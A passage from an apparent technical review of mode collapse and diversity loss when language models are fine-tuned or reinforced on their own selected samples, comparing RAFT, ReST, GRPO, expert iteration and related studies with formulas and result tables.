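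The model also learned the phrase, which still opened 46% of the samples when Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed after the third round. The formula for H assumes that the m samples are independent, so a count of 2,100 training texts is not very informative when they all depend on the same random numbers.

### Practical choices that leave few independent samples

RAFT keeps only the top-ranked sample for each prompt, so m is 1 no matter how many candidates it samples. The model avoids losing all variety in the first round only because it learns incompletely and shares parameters across prompts.

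The number of samples kept per prompt, m, falls as the threshold rises during a run. ReST generates 25 translations per sentence for Chinese–English, so a threshold that one in five passed would leave m = 5. Gulcehre and colleagues' theoretical description of ReST assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the drift caused by finite sampling.

Copying a sample does not increase m, so a training set with ten copies of each of ten samples has m = 10, not 100. Two independent samples that happen to be identical still count separately, because the formula already allows for such coincidences. If the samples have unequal weights that add up to 1, the sum of the squared weights replaces 1/m. For example, one sample with weight 0.5 and five with weight 0.1 each give a sum of 0.30, which is equivalent to an m of about 3.3.

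Greedy decoding, which STaR uses, limits m to 1. Because it involves no chance, it gives the output it picks a steady advantage instead of causing random drift. A low temperature has a similar but milder effect. At ReST's temperature of 0.8, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% becomes 62% and 38%. If the policy learned the sampled distribution exactly in each round, the first token's probability would reach 65% after two rounds, the most ReST used, and 98% after ten.

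Tie-breaking matters when a method keeps one of several samples with the same reward. Choosing among them at random favours no output, but sorting them alphabetically and keeping the first favours the same output in every round. With five equally likely outputs and best-of-4 sampling, the probability of the alphabetically first one rises from 20% to 59% in one ideal round. More training data would not help, because the arbitrary sorting rule would still rank that output above the others.

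### Does maximising expected reward cause collapse by itself?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse would happen even without sampling noise. "Expected return" is their term for average reward. They analyse a policy that assigns a separate adjustable score to each possible outcome and improves its average reward through many tiny steps. For outcomes i and j, they prove that

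rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ × aᵢ − pⱼ × aⱼ

where a is the advantage, meaning an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average.

Suppose correct outputs earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0. The policy produces two correct outputs, A and B, with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and wrong outputs the remaining 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying each advantage by the output's probability gives 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, a difference of 0.05 in A's favor. A pulls ahead of B, although they are equally good, because the policy produces A more often and A therefore receives more of the updates.

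Sinha and colleagues describe this feedback as operating even when rewards are equal, which is true of A and B only while the policy also produces something worse. Once 99% of its outputs are correct, with A and B still in the ratio 3 to 2, the rate is about 0.002. If every output has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the ratio stops changing.

### Inverse probability scaling

Their correction divides each outcome's reward by its probability, which cancels the benefit of being common. In theory, the policy then settles on probabilities proportional to reward. The four bakery names, with rewards between 0.79 and 0.83, would each get between 24% and 26%.

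IPS-GRPO applies the idea to GRPO by estimating each outcome's probability from a group of samples. If A appears 12 times in a group of 16 and B appears 4 times, it divides their rewards by 0.75 and 0.25, so both contribute the same total. A lower limit on the estimated probability keeps rare outcomes from receiving very large rewards.

The main language-model test used Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, all of them listed. The reward was 1 for any valid answer. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each trained model found. FlowRL is a competing method designed to match probabilities to rewards.

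| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

Sinha and colleagues also trained a small model that writes molecules as text. On one drug-design task, the number of distinct molecules that scored above 0.80 was 5,695 with REINVENT, an established method, and 7,371 with theirs. On a task with stricter rules about how a molecule could be made, the numbers were 1 and 1,478.

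In a simpler test, a grid had two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO chose the endpoint with 35 paths almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. A policy trained with IPS-GRPO reached both endpoints about equally often, but still used only a few of the paths to each.

The results depended on the settings. On the cause-and-effect task, the share of answers found ranged from 17.6% with groups of four samples to 43.9% with groups of 16, and the setting that worked best for groups of 16 found only 25.6% with groups of 32. The method also needs outcomes that repeat often enough to be counted, and long free-form texts rarely repeat. Probabilities proportional to reward can also be a poor target. If one output had a reward of 1 and a thousand others had 0.1, the model would produce the best one only about 1% of the time.

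### How this account fits with drift

The two explanations make different predictions. Drift disappears with unlimited samples, and with finite samples an output that starts at 41% has a 41% chance of taking over. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe needs no sampling noise and always favours the output that is already ahead.

Lochab and colleagues ran simulations that help separate drift from feedback. They used GRPO to train a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with shares of 41%, 32% and 27%, the most common one took over in all five runs. Drift alone would produce that result only about 1% of the time. When the three started with equal shares, one still took over in every run, but the winner varied: one output won three runs and the others won one each. Feedback gives no output an advantage when their shares are exactly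 equal, so sampling noise must have created the first lead, which feedback then enlarged.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a different account of which methods have this feedback. In its equations, GRPO preserves the ratios among correct outputs on average and loses variety only through drift, while STaR enlarges any initial lead until one output has all the probability. The toy runs are evidence against this description of GRPO. The STaR result assumes that an output's advantage in each small update grows with its current probability. A policy that exactly matched the selected samples would not have this bias.

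The success of IPS-GRPO doesn't show why one output takes the lead, because giving rare outcomes more weight counteracts a lead whether it came from feedback or from random drift. Drift is a more persistent problem for rejection-sampling fine-tuning than for GRPO. GRPO makes no reward-based update when every sample in a group is correct, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps training on the samples that pass, so its policy can keep drifting after it stops making mistakes.

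## What the fine-tuning loss does when it sees only good samples

Fine-tuning moves the policy towards the kept samples through many small parameter updates. The arithmetic of a single update explains why an acceptable output loses probability when it is missing from the training set, and why several passes over the same samples concentrate probability more than one step on fresh samples.

### One gradient step

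At each position in an output, the model gives every possible token a score, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the score of token v, and the sum covers all tokens u. If the training text contains token a, the loss is −log π(a). Differentiating it gives the effect of one step of gradient descent, for a step size η and scores that can move independently:

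- z(a) rises by η × (1 − π(a))
- z(v) falls by η × π(v), for every other token v

The loss raises the chosen token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. These changes don't depend on whether the other tokens were acceptable.

Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers. A and B are correct, with probabilities of 50% and 30%, and C is wrong, with a probability of 20%. One training step on A with η = 1 raises A's score by 0.5, lowers B's by 0.3 and lowers C's by 0.2. B's score falls more than C's, even though B is correct, because B was more probable. The new probabilities are 68%, 18% and 14% for A, B and C.

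This effect is weaker for longer outputs because they share tokens. If training applies the same step size to each token of "The Corner Loaf", the probability of "The Golden Crust" falls from 25% to 18%, while "Flour and Salt" and "Early Rise" each fall to 16%. "The Golden Crust" loses less because training also raises the probability of its first word, "The".

A real network shares parameters much more widely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, gives the general rule that a small step on one output changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. If the parameter changes that favour one output also favour the other, both can become more likely.

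### Fresh samples and repeated passes

If token v makes up a share q(v) of the training samples, its score changes by an average of η × (q(v) − π(v)) per sample. For fresh, unfiltered samples, q equals π on average, so the expected change is zero. For example, a token with a probability of 90% gains 0.1η in nine samples out of ten and loses 0.9η in the tenth, so the nine gains cancel the loss.

The loss therefore does not by itself push probability toward common outputs. It concentrates probability only when a filter keeps some outputs more often than others, when the samples differ by chance from the policy's distribution, or when samples stay in use after the policy has changed.

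Reusing a sample has a strong effect. If we treat the four bakery names as a single choice and train repeatedly on one sample of The Corner Loaf, with η = 1, its probability rises from 25% to 48%, 65%, 75% and 80% in four steps. Each increase is smaller than the last, but the probability keeps rising toward 100%. If we instead drew a fresh, unfiltered sample after the first step, it would be a different name 52% of the time, and in those cases the second step would lower The Corner Loaf's probability.

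RAFT and ReST both reuse samples. Extra passes over the same samples bring the model's output probabilities closer to the frequencies in the training set, including any that arose by chance.

### Entropy and covariance

A formula from Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, links these score changes to entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log π(v), change in z(v))

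The covariance weights each token by its probability. It is positive when tokens that were already more probable get larger increases in score, which lowers entropy. Entropy rises when training favours rare tokens.

Entropy is −Σ π log π, and the changes in probability must add up to zero, so for a small step the change in entropy is −Σ (change in π) × log π. Each token's probability changes by π(v) times the amount by which its score change exceeds the average, so the change in entropy is minus the covariance between log π and the score change.

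In the three-answer example, a small step on A lowers entropy by 0.12η nats, while a step on B raises it by 0.10η and a step on C by 0.16η. These changes cancel when weighted by how often the policy produces each answer. If a checker rejects C, the steps on A and B lower entropy by an average of about 0.03η nats per sample drawn. If the most common output is wrong, a filter can instead raise entropy at first.

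*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) supports the signs in this formula. Tang, Zhan and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while multiplying the training signal for selected tokens by 5 or by 0.2. In correct solutions, a stronger signal on high-probability tokens made entropy fall faster, and a stronger signal on low-probability tokens made entropy rise. Both effects reversed in incorrect solutions, where training lowers the probability of the sampled tokens.

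The formula's exact values are less well supported. Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance closely matched the measured changes in entropy and was positive for most of training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found only weak correlations between the two in five training set-ups. They suspect the optimiser explains the difference, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language-model training normally uses AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients.

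### RAFT++ against GRPO

To isolate the effect of training only on good samples, researchers usually compare it with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and gives output i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four outputs is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative advantage.

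GRPO often makes several updates before it draws new samples. To correct for this, it multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, a token in a good output gets no further direct increase once this ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a bad output gets no further direct decrease once it falls below 0.8. Many versions also penalize KL divergence from a fixed copy of the model, called the reference model.

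RAFT++ adds the ratio and the clipping to RAFT but still trains only on the best samples. Xiong and colleagues, who introduced it, compared it with GRPO on about 860,000 mathematics problems, using 1,024 prompts per iteration and four samples per prompt. The scores below are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
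| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++'s early lead faded after about iteration 100 as its progress slowed. Its entropy fell much faster than GRPO's on both models. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to reduced exploration, since a low-entropy policy produces fewer distinct lines of reasoning to select from.

Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept RAFT++'s entropy steadier on the LLaMA model and improved its rewards late in training, which gives some support to that explanation. The limit matters most for rare tokens. At 0.2, a token that starts at 1% probability reaches the limit at 1.2%, while one that starts at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. A higher limit therefore lets the probability of unlikely but successful choices rise further.

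The final gap of 0.2 points on the Qwen model is small for such a large difference in entropy. These scores are average accuracy, so they don't measure how many problems each model could solve in repeated attempts. Using failures did not always help. Reinforce, a simpler method that raises the probability of correct outputs and lowers that of incorrect ones, reached only 24.2% on the LLaMA model, below RAFT++. Dropping the prompts whose samples were all wrong improved Reinforce the most.

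### Correct samples only, or incorrect samples only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two signals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition-style math problems from the MATH dataset, with eight samples per problem. One version updated the model only on correct solutions and another only on incorrect ones. The table gives pass@k on the MATH test set, with 256 solutions drawn for each problem.

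| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% | 95.5% |

Training on correct solutions raised first-attempt accuracy by 11 points, but the untrained model was already ahead at four attempts per problem. Entropy on the test problems dropped quickly with correct-only training, stayed near its original level with incorrect-only training, and was in between with GRPO. On AMC23, a smaller contest set, pass@256 fell from 100% to 92.5% with correct-only training. The drop on AIME 2025, from 46.7% to 43.3%, is one problem out of 30.

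The gradient suggests why a penalty on failures could be gentler. If the policy samples the wrong answer C in the earlier example, a step against it lowers C's score by 0.8 and raises A's by 0.5 and B's by 0.3. Both correct answers gain, even though neither was in the sample. (The published formula has an extra factor, the sampled token's probability, because Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm. The probability ratio in their training objective cancels that factor for fresh samples.)

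This explanation is incomplete because the two objectives differ only by a constant. The probabilities of correct and incorrect outputs add up to 1, so raising one total lowers the other by the same amount. With unlimited fresh samples and tiny steps, correct-only and incorrect-only training would move the model in the same direction.

The measured difference must therefore come from the ways real training departs from that ideal, such as small samples, several updates per batch, clipping or averaging the loss over tokens. Small samples probably contribute. Once the policy solves a problem every time, incorrect-only training has no samples left to learn from, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Correct-only training still has eight solutions to imitate, so genetic drift continues, although the experiment did not measure how much of the lost entropy was due to drift.

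### How far the result generalises

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B. Correct-only training did not improve it, while incorrect-only training brought it to 94.0% on the first attempt at MATH and 98.0% within 64 attempts. But they studied only Qwen models, and incorrect-only training became noticeably worse after several hundred updates.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and found that the benefit of incorrect-only training depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it only matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. With a third model, already trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, training on only correct or only incorrect samples damaged performance.

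Under correct-only training, Qwen3-8B-Base also unexpectedly wrote shorter and shorter solutions, until it skipped the reasoning and guessed the final answer. Training reward dropped sharply, then recovered as the guesses improved. A checker that grades only the final answer counts a lucky guess as a good sample, so correct-only training reinforces guessing.

The loss of entropy was more consistent than these effects on accuracy. Training only on correct solutions shortened the outputs and reduced their entropy. A larger share of the outputs' short word sequences had already appeared in earlier correct solutions.

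### Training only on non-negative advantages

Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison within GRPO, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained one model only on tokens with advantages of zero or more and another only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. Tokens with zero advantage don't affect the gradient, so this amounts to positive-only and negative-only training. They also varied the number of updates per batch. With four updates, the later ones use samples from an older version of the policy. They scored each model by its average over five mathematics benchmarks.

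| Training | Updates per batch | Final entropy per token | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Non-negative advantages only | 4 | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Non-positive advantages only | 4 | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Positive-only training ended with the lowest entropy and the lowest pass@64. But ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch ended with almost the same entropy, so including failed samples did not prevent the decline. Going from one update to four reduced GRPO's final entropy far more than removing the negative advantages did. With the looser upper clipping limit of 0.28, four updates left entropy at 0.539.

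Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. They argue that high-probability tokens appear in more samples, so training raises their probabilities more often. This argument is not enough on its own, because each rise is small and the occasional falls are large. For fresh, unfiltered samples, the rises and falls cancel, as in the 90% example above. The experiment supports their conclusion for this training set-up better than the argument does.

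Positive-only training did not lower pass@64 on another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entropy fell to 0.028, but pass@64 rose from 54.4% before training to 58.8%, compared with 57.4% for GRPO.

Other results confirm that entropy is an unreliable guide to accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of a 500-problem MATH test with greedy decoding. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy kept rising.

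### Do tokens the model has already mastered cause the decline?

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue more narrowly in *UloRL* that the harm comes from further training on tokens the model has already mastered, meaning tokens in correct outputs with a predicted probability of at least 0.99. They tested this on three Qwen3 models with outputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Entropy gradually fell in ordinary training, but it rose in all three models when they excluded the mastered tokens from the updates.

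A single mastered token has little influence, because a step on it raises its score by at most 0.01η. But long solutions may contain many such tokens, so their combined effect could be large.

The masking experiment is weaker evidence than it appears, because masking removes the updates that raise a common token's probability but keeps those that lower it. Suppose a token has a probability of 99.5%. Its rare alternative appears in one sample out of 200, and training on that sample lowers the common token's probability. In ordinary training, small increases from the other 199 samples offset this decrease. The mask removes those increases, so entropy would tend to rise even if mastered tokens had not caused the original decline.

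Du and colleagues used the mask only when entropy fell below a target, which kept entropy stable. Their model scored 82.8% on AIME 2025 with this rule and 78.6% without it.

### From long solutions to other outputs

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where solutions are long and a checker marks only the final answer. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to open-ended medical questions. Its reward combined format, similarity to a reference answer and the verdict of a language-model judge. An output counted as positive if its reward was at least the average for its group.

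Positive-only training again reduced entropy quickly and shortened the answers. On one of the two datasets, the judge scored it highest, at 0.783, compared with 0.649 for GRPO and 0.544 for negative-only training. It also matched the reference answers least closely. Zeng and colleagues interpret the poorer match as a loss of diversity, but similarity to a reference answer does not measure how much a model's own answers resemble one another. The fall in entropy is more direct evidence of lost diversity.

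Entropy per token tracks the variety of long texts. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between it and the share of distinct word sequences in solutions to contest problems. But the entropy of a whole output is roughly the entropy per token times the number of tokens, so what entropy per token implies about whole outputs depends on their length.

At the 0.015 nats per token that positive-only training reached, a 1,000-token solution still has about 15 nats of entropy, equivalent to an even choice among some three million solutions. Two samples would rarely be identical, although they might follow the same method. At the same entropy per token, a five-token bakery name would have only 0.075 nats, equivalent to 1.08 choices, so the model would give nearly the same name every time. The experiments used long solutions, so they do not show whether training would lower the entropy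 of short outputs this far, or how many rounds it would take.

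## What repeated rounds have done in experiments

Few studies have measured how output variety changes when a model is trained for several rounds on its own selected samples. Their results conflict, partly because they used different numbers of rounds and different measures of variety.

### text-davinci-002

An early and well-known case is text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered in 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay from that year, compared it with davinci, an older model without instruction training. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the others. text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than any other number. A different prompt could make 33 or 42 the most likely number, but the most likely number usually had a probability between 10% and 70%, compared with about 1% under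 an even choice.

Raising the temperature did not restore variety. The model answered the question "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same words every time, and a temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the answers soon turned into nonsense, because senseless tokens gained probability before reasonable alternatives became nearly as likely as the model's preferred tokens. Changing the prompt had more effect, and the model's choices were much more even when the prompt imitated a Python session that generated a random number.

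The essay first attributed text-davinci-002's mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly with a reward model fitted to human judgements, usually with a KL penalty. A correction followed when several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained the model this way. OpenAI's public note at the time mentioned only a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is positive-only training.

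OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, and that model's answers to the same prompt did not concentrate on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, neither text-davinci-002 nor text-davinci-003 had consistently lower entropy than their shared base model, code-davinci-002. Text-davinci-002's answers to the original prompt may have varied less than text-davinci-003's because ordinary fine-tuning has no KL penalty, but four prompts are weak evidence, and little else about text-davinci-002's training is public.

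Measuring entropy at one token can also miss narrowing that appears only in whole texts. One user who asked both models for poems found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than the other. RLHF can certainly cause collapse when developers push it too far. The essay describes an OpenAI summarisation model that wrote summary after summary from one template, with the same misspellings.

### Translation with ReST

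The ReST experiments of 2023 tracked reward closely and variety only indirectly. On German–English translation, the model trained on human examples had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. Gulcehre and colleagues report these results for further training:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
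| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps in the second | 83.1 |

Adding unfiltered samples gained only one point, so nearly all the improvement came from selection. The second Grow step added 5.3 points on this dataset but only 0.8 on the in-house English–Chinese dataset.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the original model but gave the highest scores after one Grow step, even though a second step raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data it started with. They did not test whether a loss of variety contributed.

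The closest thing to a test of variety is best-of-n selection after training. Every version of ReST gained from drawing more samples, and after three Improve steps the best of 200 reached the maximum reward. The best version needed fewer than 10 samples to match the original model's best of 200. These gains rule out collapse to one translation per sentence, because the best of 200 identical samples would score no higher than a single sample. However, a policy with a handful of translations of unequal quality could also gain from repeated sampling.

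### ReST-EM over its rounds

Also in 2023, Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions per problem for MATH and 64 for APPS, a set of programming problems, and kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate.

On MATH, the larger model solved 41% of test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so the later rounds helped more than extra samples from the base model did. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH.

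"Beyond Human Data" compared pass@k before and after training to check for lost variety. The fine-tuned model scored higher than the base model at every k tested, and its lead was usually largest at k = 1. Its accuracy on MATH with a majority vote over 64 solutions was 48.8%, compared with 44.0% for the base model.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with correct-only training, where the untrained model was already ahead at four attempts. They updated their model many times, each time continuing from the previous update, whereas ReST-EM ran only a few rounds and fine-tuned the base model afresh in each. The two experiments also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show why the results differed. Singh and colleagues also didn't report pass@k for each round, so variety could have peaked early and then declined without showing in their results.

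### Expert iteration: variety rises, then stalls

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) measured variety after each round. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. In each round, the current model wrote 96 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1. They discarded the wrong and duplicate solutions, then trained the base model on the rest.

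They counted distinct solutions in two ways. Exact diversity treats two solutions as different if any character differs. Trace diversity compares only the sequence of calculations, much like RFT's equation lists.

Trace diversity and exact diversity both rose during the first two rounds, when accuracy also improved most. Trace diversity then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly, while accuracy rose slowly. For the larger model, exact diversity kept rising until almost every sample had its own wording after four rounds, but the new wordings did not add new ways of solving the problems.

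The early rise makes sense because these runs started without human solutions. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved only 5% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, so it had few correct solutions that could differ from one another. A policy that is usually wrong can gain variety at first, as in the earlier best-of-4 example.

In another set of runs, Havrilla and colleagues began with models already fine-tuned on human solutions. Two rounds improved both greedy accuracy and pass@96:

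| Llama 2 7B on GSM8K | Greedy accuracy | pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes over human solutions | 36% | 76% |
| Four passes over human solutions | 41% | 72% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 48% | 80% |

Expert iteration seems to add eight points of pass@96 when compared with four training passes over the human solutions, but only four points when compared with two passes, because the extra passes lowered pass@96. The extra passes also cut the number of distinct correct solutions per training question, out of 96 samples, from 3.7 to 2.9. In this experiment, repeating a small fixed dataset reduced variety more than two rounds of selection from fresh samples did.

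### Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, and averaging the weights

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 mathematics examples. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. Gemma's final answers, sequences of operations and overall meaning became less varied across 100 samples per problem.

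The examples came from an existing dataset, so the experiment isolates the effect of the fine-tuning loss from any feedback through the model's own samples. The experiment is relevant to self-training because every round includes this kind of fine-tuning.

Dang and colleagues explain the fall in pass@k with an inequality. Let ρ be the chance that the model solves a given problem in one attempt. For k of 2 or more, the average pass@k over all problems satisfies

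average pass@k ≤ 1 − ((1 − mean of ρ)² + variance of ρ)^(k/2)

Pass@k therefore falls if success rates become more unequal across problems. Suppose one model solves each problem in half its attempts, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a pass@4 of 94%, while the second stays at 50%, below the inequality's upper limit of 75%. Fine-tuning moved the models towards the second pattern by concentrating probability on one answer to each problem, whether or not that answer was right.

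To remedy this, they averaged each parameter's value after the first pass with its value from later in training. When they did this giving the two equal weight, the averaged model recovered almost all the lost pass@k and also had a higher pass@1. Sampling from the later model at a higher temperature did not work as well, because the extra randomness made individual answers less accurate. When a vote or a reward model chose among many samples on MATH problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the final fine-tuned one.

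The decline was milder in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained for five passes on 114,000 examples of mathematics, science and code. Its outputs became less varied, but its pass@k on contest problems improved more slowly rather than falling. Averaging helped this model too. Dang and colleagues followed the averaging with GRPO rather than rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so it is unknown how well averaging would work between such rounds.

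### ReST-RL finds little narrowing

*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports almost no change in variety. The method draws 30 programs per problem and uses the opening lines of the best one as an additional starting point. The model writes new endings from there, and GRPO trains it on those endings. Selection therefore affects where the new endings begin, but the model never imitates the whole selected program.

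Two rounds of Zhoubian and colleagues' method raised the share of APPS test cases that Qwen3-8B's programs passed from 11.8% to 56.5%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary GRPO. To measure variety, they sampled eight answers per problem and computed Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences each answer shares with the others, so a higher score means less variety. The base model scored 0.610, ordinary GRPO 0.620 and their method 0.613.

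These differences are tiny, which is good evidence against a collapse onto near-identical text but weaker evidence about the variety of working solutions. Self-BLEU includes wrong programs, which can fail in many different ways. As a model learns to write correct programs, the correct ones could become more alike while the average over all samples barely changes. Self-BLEU also compares wording, so programs that use different methods look similar where they share standard phrases, and the same algorithm looks new when its variables are renamed.

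### Why the results differ

| Study | Training data | Rounds | Each round starts from | Measure of variety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Own translations above a threshold, plus human ones | 1–2 | Latest policy | Gain from best-of-n | Still gains from 200 samples |
| Singh and colleagues | Up to 10 correct solutions per problem | Up to 3 | Base model | pass@k | Higher at every k |
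| Havrilla and colleagues | Distinct correct solutions out of 96 | Up to 5 | Base model | Distinct texts and calculations | Rises for two rounds, then stalls or falls |
| Dang and colleagues | Fixed dataset | None (up to 10 passes) | – | pass@k and distinct solutions | Usually falls |
| Zhoubian and colleagues | New endings to the best partial programs | 2 | Latest policy | Self-BLEU | Almost unchanged |

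The number of rounds explains part of the disagreement. Most of the reassuring results come from two or three rounds, and Havrilla and colleagues saw variety stall only after the second round. Variety does not always rise at first, since *Progress or Regress?* found that correct answers became less varied from round to round.

The number of samples kept matters for the same reason. Under the drift formula, a policy that kept ten independent samples per prompt would retain 73% of its original variety after three ideal rounds and 35% after ten. ReST-EM's cap of ten could therefore allow little visible loss over three rounds but a large loss over ten.

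Removing duplicates also slows concentration, because a solution that appears 40 times then counts only once. But if the filter removes only exact copies, a common method can still count many times by appearing in different wordings. That would fit the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, whose wording kept diversifying while its calculations did not.

Data from earlier rounds may also affect diversity. Havrilla and colleagues define each training set as the new solutions plus the previous set. *RLoop* (2025) measured the share of adjacent word pairs that solutions from a reinforcement-learning run had in common. This overlap was typically above 0.26 within one stage of the run and below 0.2 between stages, and it shrank as the stages grew further apart. A set that pools several rounds should therefore be more varied than the latest round alone, although *RLoop* did not test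 this for expert iteration.

Havrilla and colleagues found that restarting from the base model was crucial for accuracy. Its effect on variety is harder to assess, because neither they nor Singh and colleagues measured variety both with and without the restart.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion, as it did with exact and trace diversity for the larger Llama model. *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes stricter measures for code, which compare programs by structure rather than text. One counts the distinct correct strategies among k samples. Another, retention, is the share of the base model's strategies that remain accessible after training. If a model gains five new strategies and forgets five old ones, retention falls but a simple count stays the same.

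*EliteReplay* also uses "effective diversity", the average dissimilarity of two random samples, where a pair scores zero unless both samples are correct. This excludes the variety of wrong answers but makes the measure depend heavily on accuracy. Only 1% of pairs have two correct samples when a model is right 10% of the time, compared with 25% when it is right half the time. Effective diversity can therefore rise with accuracy even while the correct solutions grow more alike.

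### When lost variety lowered accuracy

A narrower policy did not necessarily do worse when it had one attempt. Greedy accuracy rose slightly in the later rounds of expert iteration while trace diversity stalled or fell, and RAFT++ finished within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model despite its much lower entropy. Dang and colleagues found that training improved pass@1 but reduced pass@32 within a single run.

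The loss of variety did more harm when the model was trained on its own samples again. Dang and colleagues trained several versions of their fine-tuned models further with GRPO. The last fine-tuned version improved slowly because its samples covered too few approaches. An earlier, more varied version did better, and the averaged model did best while needing less data. They also prove that, for a simple choice among equally good actions, Reinforce with a KL penalty ends with those actions in their original proportions, so it doesn't broaden a policy that starts narrow.

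*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a loss of accuracy on the training questions themselves. It compares the number of different questions a model solved over the course of reinforcement learning with the number the base model solved given as many samples. The trained model led at first because it quickly mastered the questions within its reach. Later it solved new questions more slowly than the base model, and it finished with fewer solved.

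The trained model's answers became less varied even on unsolved questions, where the drop was larger than average. An unsolved question gives the model no correct answer to concentrate on, so if training on one question had no effect on the others, the model should not have fallen behind. The narrowing had spread through the shared parameters to questions where the model still needed to try something different. The experiment used reinforcement learning, but narrowing could spread in the same way during rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

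## How pairwise preference training differs

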